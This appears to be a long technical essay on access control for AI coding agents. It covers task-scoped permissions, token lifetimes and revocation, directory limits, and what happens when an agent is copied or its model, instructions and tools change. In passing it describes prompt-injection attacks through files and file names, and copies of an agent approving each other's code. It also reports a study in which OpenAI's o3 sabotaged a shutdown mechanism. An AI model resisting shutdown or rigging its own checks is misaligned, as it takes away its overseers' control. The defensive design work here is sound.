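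But the agent may not know its plan yet. If it discovers that the rounding rule is in a shared library, Dana has to approve a second plan. Progent would let her do this during the task, while Silverlock would require a new task. For a coding agent, approval during the task seems reasonable before the agent has read protected data, because a planted instruction can't yet send out anything very valuable.

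Some actions, such as a change to production, deserve their own approval even within an approved plan. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate program holds the credential and carries out only the operation that matches the description, so the agent can't get approval for one action and perform another.

### Who writes the policies

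The platform team could write a template for each kind of task, such as fixing a bug or updating a library. If 200 developers each start five tasks a day, the company has 1,000 runs a day but perhaps only a dozen templates. A template broad enough for every bug still permits more than the rounding fix needs, so a person or a program has to narrow it for each run, and Dana is unlikely to do this by hand several times a day.

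A language model can quickly choose permissions for a task, but it sometimes grants too many or too few. In the MiniScope tests, commercial models chose the minimal permissions 70 to 83% of the time, and open models 20 to 34%. GPT-5's choices allowed 3 to 12% more methods than necessary on average, while Qwen3-30B's allowed more than twice as many when a task involved several applications. The models did worse where scopes overlapped or had misleading names. In Outlook, for example, `Mail.Read` looks like part of `Mail.ReadWrite` but isn't.

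Drafted permissions that are too narrow stop legitimate work. CapScope failed to complete seven repairs, and in two of them the model had left out permission to edit the source code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring false refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

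The permission ceiling also depends on what the drafting model reads. Zhou and Zhang argue that information found during a task can inform a decision without granting any authority. For example, an agent may use an issue report to find a faulty function, but the report can't authorize it to edit the login code. CapScope mostly follows this principle by drafting the ceiling before the agent opens any file. But the draft depends on file names, so an attacker who can add a file could influence the draft through the file's name. Bouras and colleagues did not test this attack.

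Logs can help the platform team correct its templates. Silverlock proposes reviewing them regularly to find permissions to remove because many successful runs never used them, and permissions to add because legitimate work keeps failing without them. A person decides on each change, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Approved changes apply only to future tasks.

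It is probably safest for people to write the templates and for a model only to narrow them. The template still limits the damage if the model's draft is too broad, and if the draft is too narrow, Dana gets a question or a failed run.

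## How should access work for agents that exist for minutes?

The rules for a task limit what Dana's agent may do while it works, but its credential can stay valid long after the work ends. If each of the company's 1,000 tasks a day involves ten separate runs, most of them helpers that finish within minutes, that makes 10,000 runs a day. If every run gets its own credential, the number in force at any moment is:

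credentials in force = credentials issued per day × lifetime in days

If a system starts 10,000 agent runs a day and gives each its own 90-day key, 900,000 keys are valid at any time (10,000 × 90). With ten-minute tokens, the number is about 69 (10,000 × 10/1,440). If a run lasts five minutes on average, about 35 runs are active at once, so roughly half of the 69 tokens belong to a run that still needs one, compared with about one in 26,000 of the 90-day keys. The remaining keys have no legitimate use, but a thief could still use them. NIST observes that companies commonly deploy short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials should be short-lived too.

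### Registering each run or each kind of agent

The company also has to decide what goes in the directory. It could create an entry when each run starts and delete it when the run ends. Or it could register the coding agent once and have the identity provider issue each run a token containing a unique run number.

Microsoft advises against giving each agent its own directory entry when there are large numbers of short-lived agents, saying this isn't "practical with directory-level identities today". It does describe a design in which one agent creates a temporary identity for a single interaction and deletes it afterwards. This limits a compromise to that session, but creating the identity adds an unpredictable delay.

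A company that gave every run its own identity could soon reach Microsoft's limits. A reply to *Unable to get tenant object quota raised* (Hayden, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support forum, gives the default limit as 50,000 objects per directory, or 300,000 once the company has verified a web domain. Microsoft can raise this limit on request. At 10,000 runs a day, an empty directory with the 300,000 limit would fill up in 30 days if nobody deleted anything. A management platform from another company, acting without a signed-in user, can create only 250 agent identities per blueprint, the template for one kind of agent. At the same rate, it would reach that limit in 36 minutes.

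Deleting entries promptly wouldn't keep the directory from filling up if deleted records still count towards its limit. According to Microsoft's *Deletion and recovery of applications FAQ*, deleted records of the type that agent identities use can be restored for 30 days, so the company would have about 300,000 of them at any time. They do count towards a separate limit of 250 objects for each user who isn't an administrator.

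Directory delays are another difficulty. Microsoft warns that when software creates several related objects in quick succession, requests can fail because the directory can't yet find an object that was just created. It recommends retrying after increasingly long pauses. Those pauses are fine when setting up a permanent agent, but awkward for a run that should finish in three minutes.

Some runs will crash before they delete their entries. If 1% do, they leave 100 orphaned entries a day. Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a preview policy that disables agent identities after 90 days of inactivity and deletes them after 455. At that rate, under this policy, the directory would hold about 45,500 orphans, of which about 9,000 would still be enabled. If an agent had a paired user account for a mailbox, deleting the agent's identity leaves that account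 behind. That account can't log in, but an administrator has to remove it separately.

Deleting an identity may not end its access immediately either. Entra Diff's *Managed Identities FAQ* (2026), which covers a similar kind of entry for programs on Microsoft's cloud, notes that some services check the directory and refuse a deleted identity's tokens, while others accept them until they expire.

### What an investigator can find later

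Suppose someone discovers in March that a run in October changed the wrong invoices. Microsoft's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other programs by default, so an investigator has to take the identifier from the log and look it up in the directory. If the company registered each run and deleted the entry in October, that lookup will presumably find nothing, so the log itself has to contain the important details.

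If the company registered only the kind of agent, the lookup still leads to the agent's owner, but it doesn't distinguish one run from the other 9,999 that day. Microsoft suggests using session identifiers inside the application to tell runs apart. An outside database doesn't have access to those, so a run number in the signed token is better. The database can copy the number into its own log, and a hijacked agent can't change it without invalidating the signature.

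| | One directory entry per run | One entry per kind of agent, one token per run |
|---|---|---|
| Directory load | 10,000 entries created and deleted each day | One lasting entry |
| After a crash | The entry remains until someone removes it | The token expires |
| Stopping one run | Disable its entry | Refuse to renew the token with its run number |
| Evidence months later | An identifier that may lead nowhere, unless the log has the details | The agent and its owner, and the exact run if services log its number |

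For each action, Silverlock would record the task, its template, the user, the agent, what the agent asked for and what it actually reached. He would also record whether the agent read, created, changed or deleted data, because reading 10,000 records is a very different incident from modifying them. The records would come from the harness, the network and the other access controls, since an attacker who can influence the model can also influence its account of what it did.

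### The Coalition for Secure AI's advice

The most detailed recommendations come from *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Staff from IBM, Intel, Google and Amazon contributed to it. The paper recommends that each running instance get its own identity, derived from an "agent card" that describes the agent's code, configuration and policy. In its example, a company puts the identity of a running invoice agent in the directory, which Microsoft advises against at high volume.

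But elsewhere the same paper calls for an identity that persists across many tasks, and an appendix suggests one identity per instance for sensitive or regulated data. The paper doesn't explain how these fit together. A lasting directory entry for the coding agent, plus a signed run number in each token, would largely meet both recommendations and avoid Microsoft's limits.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that tokens for delegated authority last seconds to minutes, and that a central service be able to revoke them almost immediately. The company should also erase an agent's private keys when the agent is no longer needed. The controls depend on the risk. An agent that answers common questions can use a short-lived service account with narrow access, while one that handles payments needs the full set of controls, including human approval.

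Under the paper's advice, a company should also be able to list every agent that was active in a given period. The suggested query returns agents that started before the period ended and hadn't shut down before it began. A run that crashes never records its shutdown, so it would appear in every later search. The system could fix this by recording an end when the run's last token expires. The Coalition gives no test results or cost figures for its advice, so the paper is better evidence of what large companies agree on than of what works.

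### Expiry or revocation?

A short token limits misuse without anyone having to send a message, but the agent has to renew it more often. For runs that last minutes, this is cheap. At 10,000 runs a day, the identity provider issues one token about every nine seconds, and few runs need a second. The load becomes significant when many agents run at the same time:

renewals per second = agents running at once ÷ token lifetime in seconds

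For 10,000 simultaneous agents, the trade-off looks like this:

| Token lifetime | Longest access after someone stops the agent | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 167 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 33 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2.8 |
| 28 hours | 28 hours, unless a notice arrives first | 0.1 |

If 10,000 agents each renew their credentials every five minutes, at evenly spread times, the identity provider gets about 33 requests a second, which a large provider should be able to handle. Simultaneous renewals are a bigger risk. If a scheduler starts all 10,000 agents at midnight and each renews exactly five minutes later, the provider gets 10,000 requests almost at once. Varying the renewal times slightly spreads the requests out.

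The last row of the table comes from Microsoft, which uses longer-lived tokens for some sessions. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) explains that these tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, because Microsoft relies on notices to cut off access. It cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". If the company with 10,000 daily runs gave each one a 28-hour token, about 11,700 tokens would be valid at any time instead of 69.

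Without notices, access can continue for up to an hour after someone deletes an account in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and building code. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) calls this delay the revocation gap.

### How Shared Signals sends a withdrawal

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for an identity provider to send security notices to other services. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, together with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the notices themselves. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, explicitly cover "human or robotic users". If Dana cancels a run at 10:25, it could work like this:

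1. Beforehand, the test database asks the identity provider to open a stream of notices. It chooses whether the provider will send each notice or the database will ask for new ones.
2. The database downloads the provider's public keys, so that it can recognise genuine notices.
3. At 10:25 the provider signs a "session revoked" notice that identifies Dana's run and can give the time and reason.
4. The database receives the notice, checks the signature and finds every session that matches.
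5. It discards any saved permission for those sessions and refuses the run's next request, even though the token hasn't expired.

Other notices report that a credential has changed or that a statement in a token is out of date. If Dana loses a role, the database could reduce her agent's access without ending the run.

SGNL, an identity company whose staff helped write the CAEP standard, explains that each service decides how to respond to a notice, so the database doesn't have to carry out step 5. A service that honours a revocation has to remember it until the token expires and apply it on all its servers. OpenID Provider Commands, an emerging protocol that South describes, is stricter because the provider sends the service a direct command to end access.

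The agent's harness also has to handle revoked tokens. In Microsoft's *Claims challenges, claims requests and client capabilities*, a service that refuses a revoked token instructs the client program to send the user back to the identity provider for a new one. An agent may be running with no user present, so its harness should stop and report the refusal instead of retrying the same token.

Stopping a single run may be difficult across products from different companies. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) requires compatible products, at a minimum, to support revocations that identify the subject by an email address or by an account name and its issuer. If 35 active runs share one account name, a notice about that account could end them all. To stop only Dana's run, both products would also have to recognise run numbers, which the profile doesn't require.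 The profile isn't final. The working group decided in September to revise it and repeat the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

Notices also take time. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, so a ten-minute token could expire before its notice arrived. A company should therefore rely mainly on expiry for runs that last minutes, and use notices for tokens that last an hour or more.

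Even with a five-minute token, a fast agent could make hundreds of queries after Dana cancelled, so South suggests limiting the number of operations per credential. With a limit of 40, the agent could make at most 40 queries, however late the revocation arrived. The database would have to count the queries, and a limit set too low would stop legitimate work.

### A job that outlasts its user's session

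Dana asks a coding agent to recalculate three years of invoices and list those affected by a rounding error. The job takes three days on a company server, but Dana logs off after ten minutes. South considers short-lived tokens tied to a user's session fundamentally incompatible with such work. The agent needs its own lasting identity and a way to keep using the authority Dana gave it.

OAuth's usual solution is a refresh token, which the harness exchanges for each new access token. Mohammad (2024), in *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*, says Microsoft's access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes and its refresh tokens 14 days or more. With one-hour tokens, Dana's job would renew its access token about 72 times, and the provider could refuse any renewal.

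But a 14-day refresh token would stay valid for 11 days after the three-day job ends, which brings back the problem short access tokens were meant to solve. The company should make the refresh token expire at the job's deadline, keep it away from the model and tie it to a private key held by the harness.

Renewal should also stay within the original grant. In Silverlock's design, each renewal checks the task's original limits again. It can't restore access that the system has removed or extend the task beyond its maximum lifetime. For Dana's job, the rules would have these effects:

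- If Dana gains access to the production database on Saturday, the job doesn't.
- If she loses access to the invoices on Sunday, the company's policy should make the next renewal fail.
- If the deadline is 18:00 on Monday, the job stops then, finished or not, and someone has to authorize a new one.

On Saturday the agent might find that some of the invoices are in an archive it can't read. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets it ask Dana for access without her having to return to the original session. The harness sends the identity provider a request with a short explanation, and the provider sends a prompt to Dana's phone. She can answer when convenient, while the agent continues with the other invoices. The harness can check for her answer at intervals, or the provider can notify it.

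South considers CIBA well suited to agents, though Kasselman and colleagues have doubts about approvals in the middle of a task. CIBA looks adequate for one clear question about an archive, but a job that needs twenty approvals over a weekend was probably planned badly. If Dana doesn't answer, the request should expire. The harness can then save its progress and stop renewing its access until someone decides what to do.

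### If Dana leaves before the job ends

If Dana leaves the company on Saturday, an administrator disables her account and revokes her refresh tokens. Microsoft's *Implement session management and continuous access evaluation* describes a procedure in which revoking the tokens also sends out a revocation event. The job loses its access when that event arrives or, at the latest, when its current access token expires.

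The agent may still need a new sponsor when its current one leaves. Microsoft offers automated tasks that transfer the role to the departing sponsor's manager and notify any co-sponsors. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says responsibility must be handed over without interruption.

The manager should not automatically take over Dana's delegation, though. Becoming responsible for an agent is different from asking it to finish a particular job, and the manager may be able to access data that Dana couldn't. The safest course is to stop the job, keep its partial results and let the manager start a new one under a new grant.

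Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause damage. South gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. If the agent stops because the person who started it leaves, the new employee could end up with an account but no laptop. If a company needs such a job to finish even when the person who requested it leaves, it should run the job under the agent's own limited permissions from the start, with a named owner who can be replaced.

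An agent with lasting access to several systems is also an attractive target. South argues that if an attacker takes it over, the company has to remove the agent's identity and permissions from every connected system, as well as revoking its current tokens.

### Keys in local files

A key in a settings file keeps working throughout the three-day job without refresh tokens or approvals. It would also keep working after Dana left, until someone remembered to cancel it.

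For short runs, the same key is valid far longer than necessary. If Dana's agent works on five tasks a day for 20 minutes each, it needs the key for 100 of the day's 1,440 minutes. A 90-day key is idle about 93% of the time, and a thief can use it during that time too. All of Dana's runs present the same key, so the database can't identify which run made a query, and cancelling the key to stop one run stops the others too.

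A small company without a directory can reduce the problem with a local proxy that gives each run its own temporary credential. The proxy can then reject that credential once the run ends and record the run number in its log. Companies that already use SPIFFE can avoid the stored key for services that accept SPIFFE certificates.

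## What happens to an agent's identity when it is copied?

A run number or a temporary credential identifies a single run only as long as nobody copies that run. Copying is easy, because a running agent is just data in a computer's memory and on its disk. Companies copy agents to make backups, move work to another server or get through a queue faster, and thieves copy whatever they can reach. What a copy can access depends on what it contains:

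| What someone copies | What the copy contains | Can it reach the test database? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The trained model, with no memory of any task and no credentials | Not until someone gives it a credential |
| A snapshot of a running agent | The agent's memory, unfinished work, keys and tokens | Yes, under the original's name |
| A credential | A key or token, with no agent attached | Yes, from any program that presents it |

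The agents on all 200 laptops already use the same weights, which don't give them access to anything. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, compares copied weights that have no resources to DNA in a test tube. The comparison is fair for Dana's company, though a thief with enough hardware could still run the model for other purposes. A copied key is dangerous even without a model, because a short script can use it to query the database, which will log the queries as the agent's. A snapshot is harder to deal with than copied weights or a copied key, because it can log in and also continue the agent's work.

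### Two processes with one key

Suppose Dana's three-day invoice job runs in a virtual machine on a company server. At 10:30 the backup system takes a snapshot of the machine's memory and disk. At 11:00 the server drops off the network. An administrator assumes it has crashed and restores the snapshot on another server at 11:05. The original virtual machine never stopped, and at 11:10 its connection comes back.

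Both processes now hold the same private key and the same list of invoices to check. The database sends each one a new random number to sign, and both pass. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature, but each process can make a new one. A longer key or a better signature method wouldn't help, because the check only shows that the caller holds the key. Short-lived access tokens don't help much either, since both processes can use the key to request new ones.

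The restored copy repeats everything the original did after 10:30. Checking an invoice twice does no harm, but if the job also emails customers about corrections, some of them will get two emails. In the log, this will look like one agent repeating itself.

### Key-bound tokens and hardware-held keys

Someone who copies only a key-bound token, such as the DPoP tokens that NIST recommends, can't use it without the private key. Mutual TLS gives similar protection without a signed proof for every request. The harness proves that it holds the key for its certificate when it opens the connection, and the service compares that certificate with a hash in the token. But a snapshot contains both the private key and the token, so an agent restored from it passes either check.

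The company could instead keep the private key in a security chip that signs on request but never releases the key. The snapshot then contains only a reference to the key. When the restored process asks the chip in the other server to sign, that chip doesn't have the key, and the login fails. Otsuka and colleagues argue that without a link to hardware, nobody can enforce a rule that an agent has only one running instance. That seems right, but a chip isn't enough to enforce the rule either:

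- The chip identifies a machine. If someone restores the snapshot on the original server, or starts 50 processes there under the same account, the chip will normally sign for all of them.
- Many virtual machines have an imitation chip made of software, and anyone who copies the whole machine may copy its contents too.
- An attacker who controls a program on the original server can pass signing requests to its chip from a copy elsewhere.
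- Bearer tokens in the snapshot keep working until they expire, because they don't need the key.

Hardware-held keys also block legitimate copies. If the server really had crashed, the administrator would have had to register the replacement before the job could continue. Such keys therefore suit Dana's laptop better than a server job that may need to move quickly.

### A separate identifier for each instance

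The company can give every process its own key and number when it starts, after attestation has established which program it is and which machine it runs on. If someone starts 50 copies in the ordinary way, the logs will then show 50 numbers. A process restored from a snapshot keeps its old number, because it resumes in the middle of a step instead of starting again, and nothing prompts it to request a new one.

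Microsoft had a similar problem with Active Directory. If an administrator restored an old snapshot of a directory server, the server could hand out account numbers it had already used. Since 2012, virtualization software has been able to give each virtual machine a generation number that changes when someone restores a snapshot. If this number differs from the last one the directory server saved, the server discards its stock of unused account numbers and gets new ones.

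An agent's harness could make the same comparison before each request and throw away its key if the generation number had changed. This would catch the administrator's mistake, but not a thief who restores the snapshot on their own hardware, because the thief can supply the old number.

### A lease with a rising number

The invoice job should have exactly one worker at a time. A lease gives one process the right to do the work for a limited period, and the service that grants leases adds a number that goes up with each grant. With a lease, the morning would have gone like this:

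| Time | What happens | Highest number the database has seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | The original gets lease 7 and sends a query | 7 | Accepted |
| 11:00 | The original loses its connection | 7 | |
| 11:05 | The administrator restores the snapshot and has the lease service grant it number 8 | 7 | |
| 11:06 | The restored copy sends a query with number 8 | 8 | Accepted |
| 11:10 | The original reconnects and sends a query with number 7 | 8 | Refused |

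The database only has to store the highest number for each job and reject anything lower. It doesn't need a record of which process is the original, and nobody has to get a message to the original while it is offline. The lease service must sign each number, or the original could write 9 in its next request.

Between 11:05 and 11:06, the database hasn't yet received number 8, so it would still accept 7. The lease service can prevent this by notifying the database of the new lease immediately, or by waiting for lease 7 to expire before it grants 8.

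The snapshot also contains number 7. If the administrator restores it without requesting a new lease, both processes can present 7 and the database will accept both. The copy can also use the shared key to obtain 8, after which the database refuses the original. The original can then obtain 9, and the two processes can keep displacing each other. This at least reveals the copy. OAuth servers can detect stolen refresh tokens in the same way. The server replaces the token at each use, and if anyone presents an old one, it withdraws the current one too. A lease service could likewise stop both processes and alert an administrator.

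In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) number the installations of Enoch, an open-source agent that can move between computers. Before a move, the old installation stops taking work, and the new one starts with a higher number. In seven supervised round trips, none of the 14 installations that an agent had left would run again.

These tests show that cooperating copies stand down. Zhao and Zhao didn't test a copy that ignores the rules, and they say that a detached copy with its own working credentials falls outside their design. They also note that outside services such as Slack don't check Enoch's numbers. Dana's company can add the check to a database it runs, but not to a code host someone else runs. For the code host, it could keep the real credential in a proxy that checks the number.

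### Fifty copies with a limit of 100 each

Sometimes a company wants many copies of an agent at once. Arbel and colleagues give an example in which an assistant starts 17 copies of itself and authorizes one of them to make purchases of up to $100. Suppose Dana's company instead gives that limit to each of 50 copies of a purchasing agent. Together they can spend $5,000 without any copy exceeding its limit. If the limit applies to each purchase, and sellers check only the signature and the amount, there is no limit on total spending.

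Giving each copy its own identity improves the logs but makes this problem worse, because each new identity comes with a new allowance. Query limits also multiply this way. If each credential allows 40 queries, 50 copies with separate credentials can make 2,000 in total.

The limit should therefore apply to the grant, with a shared record like the one the two purchasing agents needed. Dana authorizes $100 in total, every copy's token includes the grant's number, and the payment service keeps one balance for that grant.

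The company could avoid a shared balance by dividing the money in advance, with $2 for each copy. This works offline, but then no copy can buy anything that costs $30. If each copy keeps its balance in its own memory, restoring a snapshot also creates a process with another $2, and a snapshot from before a purchase brings back money that the copy has already spent. The balance has to be stored outside the agent's snapshot.

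A shared balance adds another central service that can fail, and one faulty copy can use up the money for all the others. Both risks seem better than having no limit on total spending.

### When one copy approves another's work

Suppose Dana's coding agent opens a pull request and another instance of the same agent reviews it. If the two instances have different identifiers, the code host treats them as separate users and accepts the approval, even if it has a rule against approving your own work.

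A second reviewer is valuable because they probably won't make the same mistakes as the first. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1) get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 10% still get through. Two copies with the same weights and instructions are presumably somewhere in between, so the company shouldn't assume a rate as low as 1%. Using a copy as the reviewer also helps an attacker, because a planted instruction that fooled the author may well fool its copy when it reads the same file.

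A new instance can still catch some errors if it starts without the author's conversation and is told to look for faults. It is worth running for the same reason as automated tests, but its review shouldn't count as an approval. A restored snapshot is a worse reviewer than a new instance because its memory includes whatever misled the author.

To detect approvals between copies, the directory needs to record several things about each instance:

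- the model and its version
- a hash of its standing instructions and tools
- the instance it was copied from, if there was one
- the person whose authority it uses
- any saved memory it shares with other instances

The code host would send the directory both instance numbers. The directory could then reject the approval if the two instances share an ancestor, use the same model and instructions, or act for the same person. Without the last condition, Dana could have one of her agents write a change and another, running a different model, approve it.

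Using a different model for the review should help, but models from different companies may miss some of the same problems because developers train them on much of the same text. A person other than Dana should approve changes to billing code.

### How many agents are there?

When the original invoice job reconnects at 11:10, it is reasonable to say the company has either one agent or two. Researchers disagree about how to count agents, mainly because they need the count for different purposes.

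*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an ID, so that a bank, a website or an investigator can tell which system it is dealing with. The paper defines an instance by its first user and its history of interaction. A chat session is roughly one instance. Two sessions count separately because what happens in one doesn't affect the other, unless they interact or change something they share, such as a bank account. An instance's ID can include known incidents and links to the instances it came from or created. In one example, a user's agent starts many others to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the user.

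They suggest that when a user reloads a session from a snapshot, it should keep its old ID, because its past is still relevant. If a session splits into branches that continue separately, each branch should get its own ID with a link to the common ancestor. The restored invoice job would be a reload if the original had stopped. The administrator thought it was, but the original had not stopped, so the restored job was a branch and needed its own ID.

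When an agent is copied from a snapshot, the copy and the original use the same ID unless someone corrects this. Chan and colleagues use the term "instance spoofing" for an attacker putting someone else's ID on their own instances, and copying can have the same effect by accident. They suggest binding the ID to each of the agent's outputs, for example with a signature. That fails if the snapshot contains the signing key, because both processes can then sign with it. It could work if the company hosting the agent keeps the key elsewhere and adds the ID itself, provided that the company notices the second process.

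Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user can avoid the link to an ancestor by pasting an old conversation into a new session. A host could search for similar conversations, but this would invade users' privacy. Chan and colleagues also leave IDs for agents that people run themselves to future work, which would include an invoice job run entirely on the company's own servers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still lists as open questions where IDs should be required and what they should contain.

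Arbel and colleagues ask who should be held responsible when an agent causes harm. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They want thick identity because a penalty works only if it affects the entity whose behaviour it is meant to change.

On one view, whether copies count as one agent or several depends on their goals, and identical weights or memories don't settle it. Suppose Betty does something wrong and a court punishes her identical twin, Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishment won't deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both twins are happy as long as either one succeeds, the law has to treat them as one and punish both. Similarly, two copies of a model may be rivals if a user asks one to book a flight to Istanbul and the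 other to book one to Copenhagen.

For the snapshot, the test depends on what each process wants. The two processes are one agent if each wants the invoices checked and doesn't care which of them does it, but two agents if each wants to check the invoices *itself*, even though their memories matched at 10:30. These goals are hard to check, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably read them from a model's weights.

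Some evidence suggests that models can treat their copies as relevant to their own survival. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers told them in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. This is weak evidence about the models' goals, because the researchers also told them they would never run again, and the more dramatic wording could have caused the change.

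Arbel and colleagues propose a legal arrangement that avoids the need to count AIs. Identifiable humans would own an "A-corp", a company run by AIs that could own property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would hold the company's public keys and could list what each key may do. The law would treat anything signed with the company's credentials as the company's act. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to share these credentials only with AIs that have the same goals, since others would waste the company's money. They expect A-corps that choose badly to go bankrupt. None of this has happened yet, and they think the law would eventually have to require registration because voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough.

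An A-corp makes liability clear in the snapshot case, though it doesn't prevent a customer from being charged twice. Both processes sign with the same key, so the customer can claim against one A-corp without finding out which process was the original.

A copy made from a snapshot includes the agent's key, so it can spend from the same account immediately. This undermines their argument that copying would be costly for an agent because the copy starts without assets and the original has to give it a share. The argument does hold when only the weights are copied.

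Zhao and Zhao define a lasting agent by its identity record, its memory and its software, and allow its owner to replace the model. If someone copies the record, memory and software to two servers, both copies have the same name and the same past. But Zhao and Zhao argue that copying memory doesn't copy authority, so only the copy that the owner authorizes may continue as the agent. The other can be a replica, or become a new agent if someone gives it an identity of its own.

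This is the most useful of the three accounts for access control because it translates directly into a rule for the database, to accept 8 and refuse 7. However, it describes how a system *should* work. If the database checks only the key, anyone who copies the key also gets its authority, whatever the owner intended.

Dana's company can count the agent and its copy differently for different purposes. It can log them as two instances, let only one of them act, and hold one owner responsible for both.

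### What a directory and a single machine can notice

The two basic designs catch different copies:

| Situation | Central directory | Credentials on each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone starts 50 copies | Can count and limit the copies that request credentials | Each machine can count its own processes, but nobody has the total |
| Someone restores a snapshot on another machine | May notice one key in use from two places; can refuse the older lease | The original machine notices nothing, but a hardware-held key stops the copy from logging in |
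| Someone restores a snapshot on the same machine | Sees the same machine and key, so it may notice nothing | The operating system can show both processes, and a lock can stop the second |
| A thief copies a static key | Notices nothing if the service accepts the key directly | Only the service that accepts the key can notice, for example from an unfamiliar address |
| Copies share a spending limit | Can keep one balance for the grant | Has to divide the limit in advance, or rely on the seller to keep a balance |
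| One copy approves another's work | Can compare the records of both | Has no common record to compare |

A directory can detect only the copies that contact it. If the database checks tokens itself, the two invoice processes may not contact the identity provider until they need new tokens. The use of one key from two network addresses suggests that an agent was copied but doesn't prove it, because a single machine can change address, as Dana's laptop does when she takes it home.

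Local protection is better at preventing copies from leaving a machine. A key held in hardware needs no central service, and a lock can work offline. Zhao and Zhao use such a lock to stop a second launch of the same installation. But if a copy leaves with a working key, the original machine cannot detect it.

The combined design also limits how long the credentials in a backup keep working. Every backup of the invoice server contains whatever keys were in memory when it was made, and a company may keep backups for years. If the agent uses a static key, a thief who finds last month's backup can probably still log in with that key. If the agent uses certificates that last an hour, the backup contains only an expired certificate, and the restored agent has to pass attestation again before it can reach the database.

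## Should an agent keep its permissions when it changes?

Process attestation checks the program file and the account, so the restored invoice agent would pass even with a different model, new instructions and a month of extra memory. It would keep its name in the directory and every permission attached to that name.

### What can change under one name

| What changes | Who can change it | Would the directory know? |
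|---|---|---|
| Weights that the company runs itself | Staff who retrain or replace the model; an agent that trains on its own results | Only if someone updates the entry |
| Model version behind a provider's interface | The provider | Only if the provider announces it and someone records it |
| Standing instructions | The platform team; anyone who can edit a project's instruction file | Only for instructions the company distributes centrally |
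| Tools | The platform team; Dana, when she connects an MCP server; whoever runs that server | Rarely, beyond the tools listed at registration |
| Memory | The agent, after any task; anyone whose text it saves | No |
| Skills and scripts the agent writes for itself | The agent | No |

Changes made by the provider affect the most agents at once. Companies can often request either a fixed version of a model or a general name, which the provider moves to newer versions. If Dana's company uses the general name, all 200 coding agents could have a new model on Tuesday morning without anyone at the company doing anything. Requesting a fixed version prevents this until the provider retires that version.

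Changes to an agent's tools can also be easy to miss. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to write code and run tests. The agent adds a web browser from a plug-in marketplace, and its credentials stay valid. An attacker could also replace a tool's code while keeping its name and version number.

Some agents rewrite several of these parts themselves. Shajari cites Continual Harness, a system that lets an agent refine its own prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory as it works. He also cites Harness-Zero, which trains behaviour from a specialised harness into the model's weights. The behaviour then remains after someone removes the harness, and a review of the harness alone would miss it.

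### Identity by measurement

The company could tie the coding agent's credential to its contents as well as its name:

1. The platform team approves one model version, one set of standing instructions and one list of tools.
2. A program hashes the three together: H = SHA-256(model version, instructions, tool list). (SHA-256 is a standard hash function.)
3. The team signs H and stores it with the agent's directory entry.
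4. When Dana starts the agent at 10:20, a program that the agent can't alter computes the hash again from what is actually on the laptop.
5. If the two hashes match, the identity provider issues a token. If they differ, it refuses until someone approves the new value.

Zhou's certificates work much like this. Each one names the model's provider and version and contains a hash covering all the agent's tools, including each tool's version, code and permissions. A service grants access only while the tools in use match that hash. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the public document for the agent's decentralised identifier, so any change to the model voids the agent's identity.

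The hash can cover only what the company can see. Zhou hashes the code of an open-source tool but only the public description of a closed one, so the operator of a closed tool can change what it does without changing the hash. The provider of a hosted model can do the same, because the certificate contains only the provider's name for the version.

It also matters whether an agent can alter the process that measures it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved values just before the model runs. The system exists only as a simulation, which checks once, when a request first arrives, and doesn't measure the program file or the host machine. The simulation also runs the comparison in the same process as everything else. On a real laptop, an agent that could alter that process could make it return the approved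 values.

Even a reliable hash shows only that something changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions voids the approval, and so does deleting the sentence that forbids sending customer data outside the company. The size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate its effect. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) changed one label in the start-up text for eight agent profiles. The number of self-descriptions that included the agent's full name rose from one to seven, but none mentioned the agent it descended from, before or after the change. This was a small test of self-description, with one answer per condition, and it didn't measure safety. But a reviewer who saw only the edited label would have had trouble predicting either result.

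### What protected hardware can prove

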